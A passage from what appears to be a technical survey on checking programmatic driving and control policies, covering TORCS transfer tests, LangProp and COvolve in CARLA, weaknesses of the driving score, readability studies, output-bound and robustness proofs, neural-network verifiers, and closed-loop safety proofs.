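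PROPEL's lower crash rates depended on the hand-written controller it started from, as the last row of the table shows for the two hardest tracks. With that start, its programs learned to lap Ruudskogen in 125 seconds, compared with the controller's 340, but they crashed in four of 25 seeds.

Median lap times can hide this kind of trade-off. The neural network has the fastest median on Aalborg, although 40% of its seeds crashed there. A crash counts as an infinite lap time, but the median of 25 seeds is the thirteenth-best result, so it stays finite even if twelve seeds crash.

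Verma and colleagues also tested the drivers trained on each track on the other four, for a total of 20 combinations. At least half of the seeds finished in 10 combinations for PROPEL's programs, five for its trees and two for the networks. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, because most of those trained on Ruudskogen and Alpine 2 could not finish their own track. Excluding drivers trained on those two tracks, the programs finished five of the remaining 12 combinations and the networks finished two.

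Programs mostly transferred from harder tracks to easier ones. Programs trained on G-Track or E-Road could drive the other of the two but crashed on all three harder tracks. Programs trained on Aalborg could drive G-Track, but they took 201 seconds per lap, compared with 94 for programs trained on G-Track. Networks trained on Aalborg also finished G-Track, in 91 seconds. So there was already evidence in 2019 that a network could transfer, and that programs tended to drive slowly on the tracks they transferred to.

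TORCS can produce different results even with a fixed random seed, so a finished race, unlike a CartPole episode, is only one sample of what the driver might do from the same starting position.

### The slow-driving hypothesis

A driver that learns on a track with gentle bends may never need to slow down, and will then take sharp bends on other tracks too fast. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* proposes that the 2018 programs transferred to other tracks because they drove more slowly, rather than because they were programs. If so, a network that learns to drive cautiously should transfer too.

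Based on the track lengths published with PROPEL, the 2018 network averaged about 85 km/h on Aalborg, while the program averaged 59 km/h. The program also averaged 59 km/h on Ruudskogen, a track it had not been trained on.

To test the hypothesis, the re-test changed one number in the reward, the speed weight β:

```
reward = β·V·cos θ − |V·sin θ| − V·|d|
```

V is the car's forward speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line. The first term rewards speed along the track, the second penalises speed across it, and the third penalises driving away from the centre. The original reward has β = 1 and the cautious one has β = 0.5.

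The effect is easier to see after taking V out as a common factor, for a car that is moving forwards:

```
reward = V · ( β·cos θ − |sin θ| − |d| )
```

Driving faster earns more reward at a given step when the bracket is positive and less when it is negative. Suppose that d, like TrackPos, reaches 1 at the edge of the track, and that the car points straight along the track. With β = 1, the bracket stays positive all the way to the edge, but with β = 0.5 it turns negative once the car is more than halfway from the center to the edge. For a car with d = 0.4 and θ = 0.2 radians, the bracket is 0.38 under the original reward and −0.11 under the cautious one, so driving faster earns more under the original reward and less under the cautious one.

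The re-test again used DDPG and the 29 sensors in practice mode, with 30 seeds on CG-Speedway-1 and 15 on Aalborg. It then took the networks that had learned to finish their training track and raced them on the two unseen ones. Lap times are in seconds:

| Track | Program, 2018 | Network, β = 1, 2018 | Network, β = 0.5 | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 62 | 54 | 77 | 13 of 30 |
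| CG track 2 | 101 | crash | 108 | 10 of 13 |
| E-Road | 112 | crash | 114 | 9 of 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 159 | 110 | 144 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine 2 | 197 | crash | 193 | 4 of 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 200 | crash | 166 | 4 of 4 |

Of the 13 networks that learned the easier track, 76% finished CG track 2 and 69% finished E-Road. All four that learned Aalborg finished both of its unseen tracks. The cautious networks were slower than the original ones on both training tracks, as expected from the hypothesis. But they were faster than the programs by 15 seconds per lap on Aalborg and by 34 seconds on Ruudskogen, so a network did not have to drive as slowly as the program to transfer.

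The Aalborg networks' perfect record is limited evidence of a high success rate because it comes from only four attempts. It is compatible with a true success rate as low as 47%, which would produce four successes in a row about 5% of the time (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05). The same method gives a slightly higher lower bound, about 50%, for the 10 successes in 13 attempts (76%).

### What the re-test changes

In the re-test, changing one coefficient in the reward was enough to produce networks that finished all four tracks. This refutes the claim that networks cannot transfer between these tracks, which was the best reason for crediting the 2018 result to the programmatic form.

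It remains true that the programs finished the unseen tracks, steered more gently and drove further with missing readings. The re-test did not repeat the measurements of steering or of driving with missing readings. A cautious network might also steer gently, but nobody has shown this in TORCS.

Training the cautious networks was unreliable, too. Of the 30 seeds started on CG track 2, 10 produced a driver that could handle the track, and on Ruudskogen 4 of 15 did. This doesn't favour programs, because NDPS needs a network that has already learned the track, and its crash shares in the 2019 study were no better than the networks'.

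The policy language may still matter because it produces slow drivers. A controller that holds the engine near a fixed speed cannot take full advantage of a straight, whatever the reward, so the restriction to PID controllers may have unintentionally limited the programs' speed. The re-test's conjecture is that NDPS and PROPEL would also fail to transfer if they found faster policies for the training tracks. A simple check would be to raise the engine-speed targets in a learned program until its lap times match the network's, then race it on the unseen tracks. Without such an experiment, the evidence shows that cautious driving was enough for networks to transfer, but not that it fully explains the programs' success.

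For someone concerned with safety, all of these races have the same limitation. An empty track has no pedestrians, traffic lights or other cars, and the only failure that the studies count is a crash. (The 2018 study also proved some properties of its programs, but those proofs did not include the car's physics.)

### Code policies in city traffic

CARLA is an open-source simulator of urban driving with traffic, pedestrians, weather and working traffic lights. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving in the CARLA Simulator* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers. It lists success rate, collision rate, lane deviation and a combined driving score as the most common measures, and identifies safety guarantees as a persistent problem.

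*LangProp* (Ishida, Corrado and colleagues, 2024) used a language model, GPT-3.5, to write driving policies for the CARLA simulator as Python functions. The system runs each function on driving data, scores its choices, and sends the code back to the model with the worst-scoring cases for improvement. A training run used about 2,800 model responses and cost roughly $150. After training, the car runs only the Python code. On CartPole, the same method found a perfect policy in nine of ten runs.

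The driving function receives the exact position, direction, speed and size of every vehicle and pedestrian within 50 metres, as well as the distance to the next red light and stop sign. It returns a turning angle and a speed of 6, 1 or 0 metres per second. A separate PID controller operates the pedals and the wheel. The experiment therefore tests decisions made with perfect information and provides no evidence about recognising pedestrians in camera images.

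Ishida and colleagues tried several ways of training and tested the results on 26 routes, most of them in towns that the training routes did not include. They first had the functions imitate recordings of a hand-written expert driver. Then they added situations from the learned policy's own driving, as in DAgger, and finally penalties for collisions and traffic violations:

| Training | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction factor |
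|---|---|---|---|
| Expert recordings only | 0.0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Recordings and own driving | 41.3 | 95.3% | 0.44 |
| Recordings and own driving, with penalties | 61.2 | 95.2% | 0.64 |
| Own driving only, with penalties | 80.9 | 92.0% | 0.89 |
| Hand-written expert | 95.2 | 98.3% | 0.97 |

The infraction factor starts at 1 and falls with each violation. The policy in the first row has a perfect factor because it never moved. Ishida and colleagues found the cause by reading the code, which set the speed to zero whenever the current speed was close to zero, so a stopped car could never start again. The rule still matched the expert most of the time, because a stationary car in the recordings usually stays still at the next moment. A neural network can learn the same mistake, but nobody could find it by looking at the weights.

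Reading a policy's code can reveal safety problems as well. One published LangProp policy, about 150 lines long, reads the direction each pedestrian and vehicle is facing but never uses it. It treats a pedestrian beside the road as a hazard only within two metres of the car's path. Someone walking towards the road at 1.5 metres per second crosses those two metres in 1.3 seconds, during which a car at full speed travels eight metres. The hand-written expert projects everyone's movement up to two seconds ahead. A tester who notices this omission can write a scenario with a pedestrian approaching from the side instead of waiting for one to occur by chance.

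### What the driving score counts

The official CARLA driving score averages one product over all N routes:

```
driving score = (1/N) · Σ Rᵢ · Iᵢ
```

Rᵢ is the percentage of route i that the car completed, and Iᵢ is the infraction factor for that route. Each violation multiplies the factor by a fixed coefficient: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign.

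This gives very different drives similar scores. A car that completes its route but hits a pedestrian scores 50, and so does a car that stops halfway without breaking any rule. A car that completes the route but runs three stop signs scores 51. The score can even reward a violation. If a light halfway along the route is stuck on red, a car that waits there forever scores 50, while a car that runs the light and completes the route scores 70.

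Separating the two factors helps only a little. If no route had more than one violation, LangProp's average factor of 0.89 on the test routes could mean that the car hit a pedestrian on about six of the 26 routes, or that it ran a stop sign on about 14. An engineer would respond very differently to these two records.

The rules can also change between benchmarks that use the same formula. Longest6, a set of longer routes with denser traffic, sets the stop-sign coefficient to 1, so running a stop sign does not lower the score. The best LangProp policy scored 55.0 there, with an infraction factor of 0.73, but neither number measures whether it obeyed stop signs.

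### Programs and traffic that evolve together

LangProp used fixed routes. Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, had a newer model, GPT-5.2, write both the driving policies and the traffic situations. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes several variations of the current driving policy, and the one with the highest success rate in the latest situation joins a growing collection.
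2. A simulator measures how often each policy succeeds in each situation so far.
3. An optimiser finds the mixture of policies with the best worst-case success rate over these situations.
4. The model writes several new situations, and the one in which this mixture does worst joins the collection.

If mᵢⱼ is the success rate of policy i in situation j, and pᵢ is the probability of using that policy, step 3 solves

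```
maximise over p:   min over j of  Σᵢ pᵢ · mᵢⱼ
```

Suppose policy A succeeds 90% of the time in light traffic and 30% in heavy traffic, while policy B succeeds 40% and 80% of the time. Choosing A in 40% of episodes and B in the rest gives a success rate of 60% in both kinds of traffic, whereas neither policy alone can guarantee more than 40%.

A mixture of policies is a good way to keep old skills while learning new ones, but it complicates verification. The car draws one policy at the start of an episode and uses it throughout. If a specification must hold in every episode, a proof must cover every policy the car might draw, not just the best one.

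COvolve's success measure is stricter than the driving score. An episode counts as a failure if the car hits anything, runs a red light or takes too long, and good driving elsewhere on the route can't make up for it. COvolve trained its policies in CARLA's Town01 and tested them in Town02, which has sharper turns, narrower lanes and more intersections. The optimised mixture succeeded in 71% of episodes, the latest single policy in 62%, and a mixture that used all policies equally often in 13%. Each figure averages two runs of the whole process, with 100 episodes per run. The two runs differed enough that the lead of 71% over 62% could easily be due to chance.

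Even the best result has a failure rate of 29%, in a town that Sygkounas and colleagues consider easier than the traffic situations their system generated. Some of those failures may be harmless timeouts rather than collisions, but the success rate alone does not distinguish the two. The results in the generated situations do not give a violation rate either, because the language model generated that traffic to make the policies fail, much like the directed searches in the previous section.

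The final programs also weaken the case for readability. Sygkounas and colleagues call them "too extensive to analyze line by line" and describe their main features in prose instead. The best CARLA policy, for example, distinguishes a parked car from a queue at a light, and briefly enters the opposite lane to pass the parked car if there is no oncoming traffic. Such a description is useful for planning tests, but verification requires the code, and a summary would probably omit a defect like LangProp's unused pedestrian direction.

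Each of these studies counts a different set of failures:

| | TORCS races | LangProp, official routes | LangProp, Longest6 | COvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | can end the race | lowers the score | lowers the score | failure |
| Red light | none on the track | lowers the score | lowers the score | failure |
| Stop sign | none on the track | lowers the score | not counted | not counted |
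| Incomplete route | counts as a crash | lowers the score | lowers the score | failure |
| Speeding | not counted | not counted | not counted | not counted |

### What a driving test should report

Before a driving test can count as evidence about safety, it should follow the test protocol from the previous section, and its report should also include:

- A separate count for each kind of violation, per kilometre or per hour, and a list of the traffic rules that the test ignored.
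- The total distance. LangProp's 26 test routes add up to about 40 kilometres. If collisions happen independently and at a steady rate, a perfect record over that distance would still be compatible with one collision every 13 kilometres.
- The average speed. A comparison between two kinds of policy should include a test in which both drive equally fast.
- The number of training seeds that never learned to drive, and the rule for choosing the final policy.
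- The roads, weather, traffic density and behaviour of other road users, along with which of these the developers had already used for training or selection.
- The source of the inputs. Exact positions from the simulator are much easier to use than camera images, and the test should also cover noisy and missing readings.
- The complete control software, from the policy down to the controller that operates the pedals. If the car chooses between several policies, each one needs its own results.
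- Whether the simulator can repeat a run exactly, and recordings of all failures so that other people can examine them.

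## Checking the program without its environment

The tests in the previous two sections need a simulator or a real system to run the policy in, but other checks need only the program. A person can read it, and a tool can bound its output or prove that small sensor errors leave its decision unchanged. These checks take little effort and work even when nobody has equations for the physics, as with Atari Pong.

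### What people find by reading

User studies of readable policies have mostly tested whether people can predict what a policy will do. In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2021) recruited 231 people online and showed them a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Participants watched four short clips and predicted the car's next actions. They then repeated the task with one of four explanations: a decision tree, the same logic as if-else code, a written description, or a simplified version of that description.

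Participants got about 1.3 more of the four questions right with the tree than with the simplified text. They also did better with the code than with the simplified text on a score that accounted for confidence and the first round. But people with little computing experience predicted better with the simplified text than with either the tree or the code. Participants also rated the simplified text as more useful than both, and one called the code "functionally useless". The trees in this study had at most 15 nodes.

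Two smaller studies used similar tasks. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 people traced the decisions of CartPole policies by hand. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) used 144 questions about logic programs extracted from neural networks. Accuracy was always above the 50% expected from guessing, but the paper calls the study minimal.

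Predicting an action is easier than noticing that the action is wrong. Tambwekar and colleagues first showed some participants a video in which the car crashed. They could have tested the harder task by asking participants to find the cause in the policy, but they did not.

The better evidence comes from individual cases. Reading the code revealed why one LangProp car never moved, and that another LangProp policy ignored which way pedestrians were facing. In toy Pong, Bastani and colleagues located a bad decision in a 31-node tree, but only after a solver had found a starting state from which the paddle missed the ball. These examples suggest that reading works best for finding omissions, such as an unused sensor or a missing case, and for explaining a known failure. It is much less likely to reveal a wrong number, because a reader can't tell from the text whether a threshold should be 0.10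 or 0.11.

### When a program becomes too large to read

No study has measured the size at which people stop finding faults. The successful cases involve a few dozen nodes or about 150 lines of code, while the developers of COvolve gave up on reading their own final programs line by line. A few dozen nodes is therefore a reasonable guess for a tree, but size is only part of the difficulty. *Scheduling That Speaks* prints a program with just two tests and three possible actions, and the first test is

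```
1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0
```

The five variables describe the state of a factory, such as the share of machines that are free (AM). If all five are 0.5, the sum is 0.235 and the program gives priority to the job with the most work remaining. If ST, which describes the balance of the shortest remaining operations, rises to 0.7, the sum becomes negative and the second test selects the job with the fewest operations remaining. A reader can trace this decision with a calculator, but the short program does not help with the much harder question of whether the factory should reverse its priorities at that point.

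Researchers have looked for ways to measure readability without the expense of user studies. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) uses one language model to describe a program in English and another to rebuild the program from the description. The more closely the two programs match, the higher the score. Obfuscated programs scored lower, so the measure does respond to clarity. But it does not measure correctness, so a clearly written program that steers into a wall should still score well.

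Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, used the number of leaves as their measure and tried to reduce it, starting from trees with up to 1,024 leaves. Their main method runs the policy, counts how often each node is visited, removes a batch of the least-visited nodes, and runs the smaller tree. If the average return has fallen too far, it tries smaller batches. In CartPole, the last step shown reduces the tree from eight leaves to six without loss of performance. In LunarLander with continuous control, a tree with 32 leaves still earned 206, compared with 237 for the original 1,024.

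This method has a serious safety weakness because the least-visited nodes may be the ones that handle rare emergencies. Suppose a CartPole branch matters in one episode out of 1,000, and removing it makes the pole fall in that episode. The average return drops by at most 0.5 points out of 500. If the method tolerates a 5% loss per step, it allows drops of up to 25 points. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, but their safeguard is to check the return, which this kind of failure barely changes.

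One of Ringer and Tokic's pruning operations replaces a test with an action when both branches lead to that action. Every decision stays the same, so any earlier proof still applies. After any other pruning, an engineer has to repeat the proofs. Ringer and Tokic also say that user studies are necessary, since a larger tree with familiar variables may be easier to understand than a smaller one.

### Bounds on the action

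A tool can prove a bound on the output without anyone understanding the program. One way is to search for a violation with an SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. To prove that acceleration never exceeds 60, the tool would give the solver three constraints: the sensor readings lie in their normal ranges, the output is what the program computes from those readings, and the output is above 60. The bound holds if no readings satisfy all three, and any readings that do are a counterexample.

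For a short formula, interval arithmetic is enough: find the lowest and highest value of each term and add them up. PROPEL's acceleration program for TORCS, which Verma and colleagues printed in 2019, has the same form as the 2018 program from the opening section:

```
if −0.011 < TrackPos < 0.011:  target = 0.45
else:                          target = 0.39

acceleration =  3.54 × (target − rpm now)
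             +  0.03 × (sum of (target − rpm) over the last five readings)
             + 53.39 × (previous rpm − rpm now)
```

If every rpm reading lies between 0 and 1, the terms have these ranges:

| Term | Target 0.45 | Target 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | −1.95 to 1.59 | −2.16 to 1.38 |
| Integral | −0.08 to 0.07 | −0.09 to 0.06 |
| Derivative | −53.39 to 53.39 | −53.39 to 53.39 |
| Sum | −55.42 to 55.05 | −55.64 to 54.83 |

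The output of the whole program therefore lies between −55.64 and 55.05. This range is a slight over-approximation because the terms cannot all reach their extremes together. The derivative term is highest when the previous reading is 1, but the integral term is highest when all five readings, including the previous one, are 0. Accounting for this narrows the range to between −55.61 and 55.02.

Most of this range is unusable, because the simulator accepts only values from 0 (no gas) to 1 (full gas). Verma and colleagues had a similar result in 2018. They proved that the output of their acceleration program stays between −54.53 and 53.03, and that the steering output stays within 101.08 of zero, although steering commands run only from −1 to 1. (The printed coefficients of the acceleration program give a slightly narrower range, −51.19 to 50.55.) They called the bounds "not very useful" in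 TORCS, because the simulator limits every command to its permitted range anyway. With such a limit in place, any program satisfies the bound, including one that drives unsafely.

A bound matters more when the program controls the motor directly. Even in TORCS, though, the calculation shows that the derivative term dominates the controller's output. If the engine has been steady at its target, a drop in rpm of less than 0.02 between two readings takes the command from zero to full gas. The extreme values of ±55 would require the rpm to jump across its entire range within 20 milliseconds. A real engine is unlikely to do that, although a missing sensor reading can cause a smaller jump.

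### Smoothness

The 2018 study also proved that if the rpm changes by less than 0.006 in total over the last six readings, two consecutive acceleration commands differ by less than 0.49. Readers can reconstruct the proof by hand from two numbers in the section on specifications: the largest coefficient on an rpm change, 52.77, and the jump of about 0.16 when the program switches branches.

```
largest effect of the rpm changes:   52.77 × 0.006               ≈ 0.317
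effect of switching branches:        (3.97 + 5 × 0.01) × 0.04    ≈ 0.161
total:                                                           ≈ 0.478  < 0.49
```

That jump makes the program fail the stricter smoothness definition given earlier. The 2018 property avoids this problem by allowing a fixed amount of change.

The 0.49 limit is loose, since it lets the accelerator move through almost half its range in a single 20-millisecond step. It also applies only while the engine speed is nearly constant. The corresponding proof for a steering program limits the change in steering to 0.11 when the car's position on the track is equally steady. Verma and colleagues connect this limit with the gentle steering in their races, but the proof does not rule out a sharp turn when the position changes faster.

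### The robustness of a decision tree

Bastani and colleagues measure a tree's local robustness at a state s₀ by finding the smallest error that changes its action, one leaf at a time. They skip the leaves that have the same action as s₀, and for every other leaf they solve a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear:

```
minimise ε over all states s, subject to:
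    s passes every test on the path to this leaf
    |s_i − s₀_i| ≤ ε   for every variable i
```

(Their paper prints "max" instead of "minimise", but the stated purpose is to find the closest point.) The solution is the smallest error that could move the state into that leaf. The smallest such error across all these leaves is the tree's robustness at s₀.

Here is an invented tree for CartPole with two splits:

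```
if ω > 0.10:        push right      (leaf A)
else if θ > 0.05:   push right      (leaf B)
else:               push left       (leaf C)
```

At θ = 0.02 and ω = 0.04, the tree pushes left. Reaching leaf A requires ω to rise by 0.06, and reaching leaf B requires θ to rise by 0.03. The robustness is the smaller of these, 0.03. At θ = 0.07 and ω = 0.16, the tree pushes right, and only leaf C has a different action. Reaching it requires θ to fall by 0.02 and ω by 0.06. Both errors can happen at once, so the robustness is the larger of the two, 0.06.

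With single-variable tests like these, each leaf is a box and subtraction gives the answer. The linear program becomes useful when a test combines several variables. The *DiPRL* program for CartPole, for example, pushes left if −0.16 − 0.31x − 2.1v − 6.6θ − 2.3ω is positive. When all four variables are zero, the sum is −0.16. Lowering all four together raises it fastest, so the robustness is 0.16 / (0.31 + 2.1 + 6.6 + 2.3), or about 0.014. If only the pole's angle changed, it would have to change by 0.024 radians to flip the decision, but errors of just over 0.014 in all four readings can flip it.

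Bastani and colleagues computed the robustness of their 769-node Pong tree at five random states. Each calculation took just under 2.9 seconds, and the results ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. For comparison, they ran Reluplex on a neural network at the same five states. Four of those calculations took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds, and the fifth had not finished after an hour. The tree's values were also more precise, to within 0.00001 instead of 0.1.

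However, Bastani and colleagues trained the network separately instead of using the tree's teacher, because the teacher played from images. The experiment therefore compares two different policies at five states, and the tree's advantage ranges from a factor of four to more than a thousand.

### Neural networks then and now

Neural verifiers have improved considerably since 2018. Many propagate bounds through the network layer by layer, much like the interval calculation above, and split the inputs into smaller regions when the bounds are too loose. For example, a network might compute max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0) for x between −1 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so interval bounds give a sum between 0 and 2. If the verifier splits the inputs at x = 0, one term is zero in each half, and the bounds tighten to the correct range of 0 to 1.

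In the worst case, the number of splits grows exponentially. Marzari and colleagues point out that exact verification of these networks is NP-hard, so no known algorithm handles every large network efficiently. In practice, though, the tools have improved a lot. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual competition for these tools, which includes 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. The original checks of these networks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per check. Another benchmark contains an image network with 138 million parameters, although some of its tests change only a single pixel.

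The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation and splitting on graphics processors. A year earlier, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), it had solved all 80 problems in a benchmark about the stability of a neural controller for a drone. It proved 68 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 12. (That benchmark also includes the drone's physics, approximated by a second neural network.)

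A different approach is to convert the network into a tree. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree Controllers*, did this for networks of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Their smallest example has one hidden neuron, z = max(x₁, 0), and chooses the action with the highest of three scores: 0.001, 0 and z. If x₁ is at most 0, then z is 0 and the first action wins. If x₁ is positive, z equals x₁, and the third action wins once x₁ exceeds 0.001. The equivalent tree is

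```
if x₁ ≤ 0:            action 1
else if x₁ ≤ 0.001:   action 1
else:                 action 3
```

Larger networks can be converted to trees in the same way. The tree tests whether each neuron is on or off, skips tests whose result is already certain, and then compares the scores. Unlike VIPER's trees, which only imitate their teachers, this tree makes exactly the same decision as the network in every state, so an engineer can verify the tree and run the network.

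Chang and colleagues converted each of their test networks to a tree in under a minute. In multi-step checks, checking the tree was up to 21 times as fast as checking the network in MountainCar, and up to twice as fast in CartPole. The networks were small, with at most a few dozen neurons per layer in the published examples. Chang and colleagues used their own solver for both forms, so the speed-up does not show that checking the tree would be faster than checking the network with a specialised neural verifier.

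The size of the tree provably grows only polynomially with the width of the network, but the exponent is roughly the number of inputs times the number of layers. The bound is manageable for CartPole, which has four inputs, but far too large to be useful for a TORCS driver with 29 sensors. A converted tree may also be hard to read, since its tests combine many variables and it can have a great many leaves.

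The 2018 timings are therefore poor evidence about the present gap. A current verifier could probably handle a network with a few hundred neurons and a handful of inputs, at least for small regions. Trees keep some real advantages for checks of a single decision:

- The work grows in proportion to the number of leaves. A tree with thousands of nodes is too large to read, but a tool can still check every leaf.
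- Comparing one reading with a threshold involves no rounding. A neural network performs long sums in finite precision, and Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample very close to a boundary can be valid on one system and invalid on another.
- The checking software is simple. Neural verifiers are complex enough that the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards only 10 for a right one.

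For someone choosing between a tree and a network, these advantages probably don't justify a large loss of return if only single decisions need checking. They may matter more in multi-step proofs, where the verifier has to analyse the policy again at every step.

### Checking code written by a language model

A language model can write robot programs that are too varied for a fixed tree format, but a solver can still check some of their logic. *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents NeSyRo, a system for a robot arm that moves objects, opens drawers and operates switches. The language model GPT-4o-mini turns an instruction into a task specification and a Python program. The SMT solver Z3 checks whether the program satisfies the specification. If it does not, the model uses a description of the violation to revise the code.

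Suppose the task is to put a tomato in a drawer, and the specification requires the drawer to be open first. The solver can reject a program that places the tomato before opening the drawer, but it cannot determine whether the drawer is locked. A program that works only if the drawer is unlocked can therefore satisfy the specification and still fail.

NeSyRo therefore adds a second stage. It estimates whether each action is likely to work in the current situation, and if the estimate is low, it writes a short program to gather the missing information, for example by checking the lock. Ahn and colleagues compared the whole system with code that had no checks and with an earlier method that uses only an SMT check. The table gives success rates in simulation, first with more than half of the essential observations missing and then with none missing:

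| Task | Missing: no check | Missing: SMT check | Missing: NeSyRo | Complete: no check | Complete: SMT check | Complete: NeSyRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects | 25% | 25% | 70% | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Operating objects | 20% | 35% | 70% | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| Auxiliary actions | 25% | 30% | 60% | 85% | 85% | 95% |
| Long tasks | 0% | 0% | 45% | 40% | 55% | 65% |

The SMT check alone raised success by an average of five or six percentage points, a small gain for an experiment with ten trials per condition. NeSyRo's second stage probably accounts for most of its lead when observations are missing. Newer language models would make fewer mistakes in the code, but they still could not determine whether a drawer was locked without an observation.

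Another weak point is that the same model writes both the specification and the code. If the model misinterprets the instruction, both can contain the same mistake, and the solver will find that they agree. A person should at least review the specification, which is usually shorter than the program.

Some failures have causes outside the program. In tests with a real robot arm, NeSyRo succeeded in only 20% of the tasks that involved auxiliary actions such as turning on a light, even with complete information. Ahn and colleagues attribute this mainly to the arm missing the light switch.

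### Why a correct program can still be unsafe

The proofs about bounds, smoothness and robustness in this section do not use the dynamics f, so they hold for any f. If someone wires a balancing cart's motor backwards, so that "push left" moves the cart right, the pole falls even though the program has not changed and every proof about its text still holds.

These proofs also don't show that the action is correct, as in the earlier example of a cart that always pushes right. Proving a rule about specific actions, such as never choosing "forward" with an obstacle directly ahead, is more informative. But even if the policy obeys this rule, the robot may already be moving too fast to stop, or it may turn left into a second obstacle. Ruling out these outcomes requires an equation for the robot's motion. The earlier results can then become part of the proof. For example, a proved limit on acceleration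 also limits how far the robot can travel before its next decision.

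## Proving that the policy and its environment stay safe

A proof about the closed loop has to cover every state that the policy and its environment can reach together. A one-variable example is enough to show the main techniques.

### A proof by hand

Suppose that x is the position of a cart on a short track, and that the policy is a tree with two leaves:

```
dynamics:   x′ = 0.9x + 0.2a
policy:     a = +1 if x ≤ 0,  otherwise a = −1
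start set:  −0.1 ≤ x ≤ 0.3
safe set:   −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.5
```

The start set contains infinitely many states, but the policy treats them in only two ways. A verifier can therefore split the interval at the tree's threshold and apply the dynamics to both ends of each piece:

```
[−0.1, 0]  with a = +1   becomes   [0.11, 0.2]
(0, 0.3]   with a = −1   becomes   (−0.2, 0.07]
```

A round bracket marks an end point that does not belong to the interval. Both results lie in the safe set, which proves safety for one step. In the next step, [0.11, 0.2] does not split and moves to [−0.101, −0.02]. The other interval contains the threshold, so it splits again and produces (0.02, 0.2] and (−0.2, −0.137]. All three intervals are safe, and repeating the calculation n times gives a proof for n steps.

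Without the split, the verifier would use only the fact that the action lies between −1 and 1, and it would get [−0.29, 0.47] after one step and [−0.461, 0.623] after two. The second interval extends beyond 0.5, so the verifier would report a violation that can never happen.

Proving safety for all time takes a different argument. Take the set [−0.3, 0.3] and apply one step to it:

```
[−0.3, 0]  with a = +1   becomes   [−0.07, 0.2]
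(0, 0.3]   with a = −1   becomes   (−0.2, 0.07]
```

After one step, a cart that starts in [−0.3, 0.3] is in [−0.2, 0.2], which is inside the original set. The same argument applies to every later step, so the cart never leaves [−0.3, 0.3]. This set also contains every start state and no unsafe state, so it is an inductive invariant. Checking one step therefore proves that the cart stays safe for any number of steps.

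In this example, the safe set itself would also have worked as the invariant, because it maps into [−0.25, 0.25]. CartPole is harder because some of its safe states lead to a fall whatever the policy does. The invariant must exclude those states, and finding a suitable set is usually the difficult part of the proof.

### Unrolling the loop into a formula

An SMT solver can check a fixed horizon without computing any intervals. The engineer writes one copy of the state for each step, links the copies with the policy and the dynamics, and adds the claim that something goes wrong:

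```
−0.1 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.3

for each t from 0 to n − 1:
    ( xₜ ≤ 0  and  xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ + 0.2 )   or   ( xₜ > 0  and  xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ − 0.2 )

|x₁| > 0.5   or   |x₂| > 0.5   or   …   or   |xₙ| > 0.5
```

If the solver finds numbers that satisfy the formula, they form a trajectory from a start state to a violation. If it proves that no such numbers exist, the policy is safe for n steps. The formula describes the model exactly, so there are no false alarms.

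Verification is difficult because there are so many possible action sequences, about 10⁶⁰ over 200 steps even for a tree with two leaves. A solver can rule out many sequences at once, but it is not guaranteed to rule out enough.

Bastani and colleagues used this method for their ten-step CartPole proof. The solver Z3 took 1.5 seconds for a tree with three nodes. Sines and cosines are hard for such solvers, so the researchers replaced the physics with a linear approximation, s(t+1) = A·s(t) + B·a(t), which is accurate while the pole is nearly upright. They did not bound the approximation's error, so the proof strictly applies only to the linear system, not to the simulator. To fix this, they suggest enclosing the true dynamics between upper and lower linear bounds. For angles up to 12 degrees, for example, sin θ differs from θ by less than 0.0016. If the solver let the sine take any value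 within that margin, the proof would cover its true value.

Ten steps is also a weak requirement. Under the standard simulator's equations, if the cart starts at rest with its pole upright, a policy that always pushes right drops the pole at the ninth step. A ten-step proof rules out little more than policies about as bad as this one.

Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019), in *MoËT*, repeated the proof with the same horizon and linear approximation for richer policies, which contain several small trees, called experts, and a gate that chooses which expert to use. The gate computes a weighted sum of the state variables for each expert, turns the sums into probabilities with an exponential function, and picks the most probable expert. Exponentials are another obstacle for the solver, but the formula can leave them out because the expert with the largest sum also has the largest exponential.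 Verification took between 5.5 and 11.7 seconds with two experts and up to 336 seconds with eight.

A verifier can split a longer horizon into blocks. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) contrasts "one-shot" verification, which unrolls the whole horizon, with a recursive version that unrolls only a few steps at a time. The recursive version encloses all the states reachable after those steps in a rectangle, then starts the next block from that rectangle. A 200-step horizon, for example, becomes 20 formulas of ten steps each. However, every rectangle contains some states that the system cannot reach, and the next block treats them as reachable.

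### Following sets of states with VESPA

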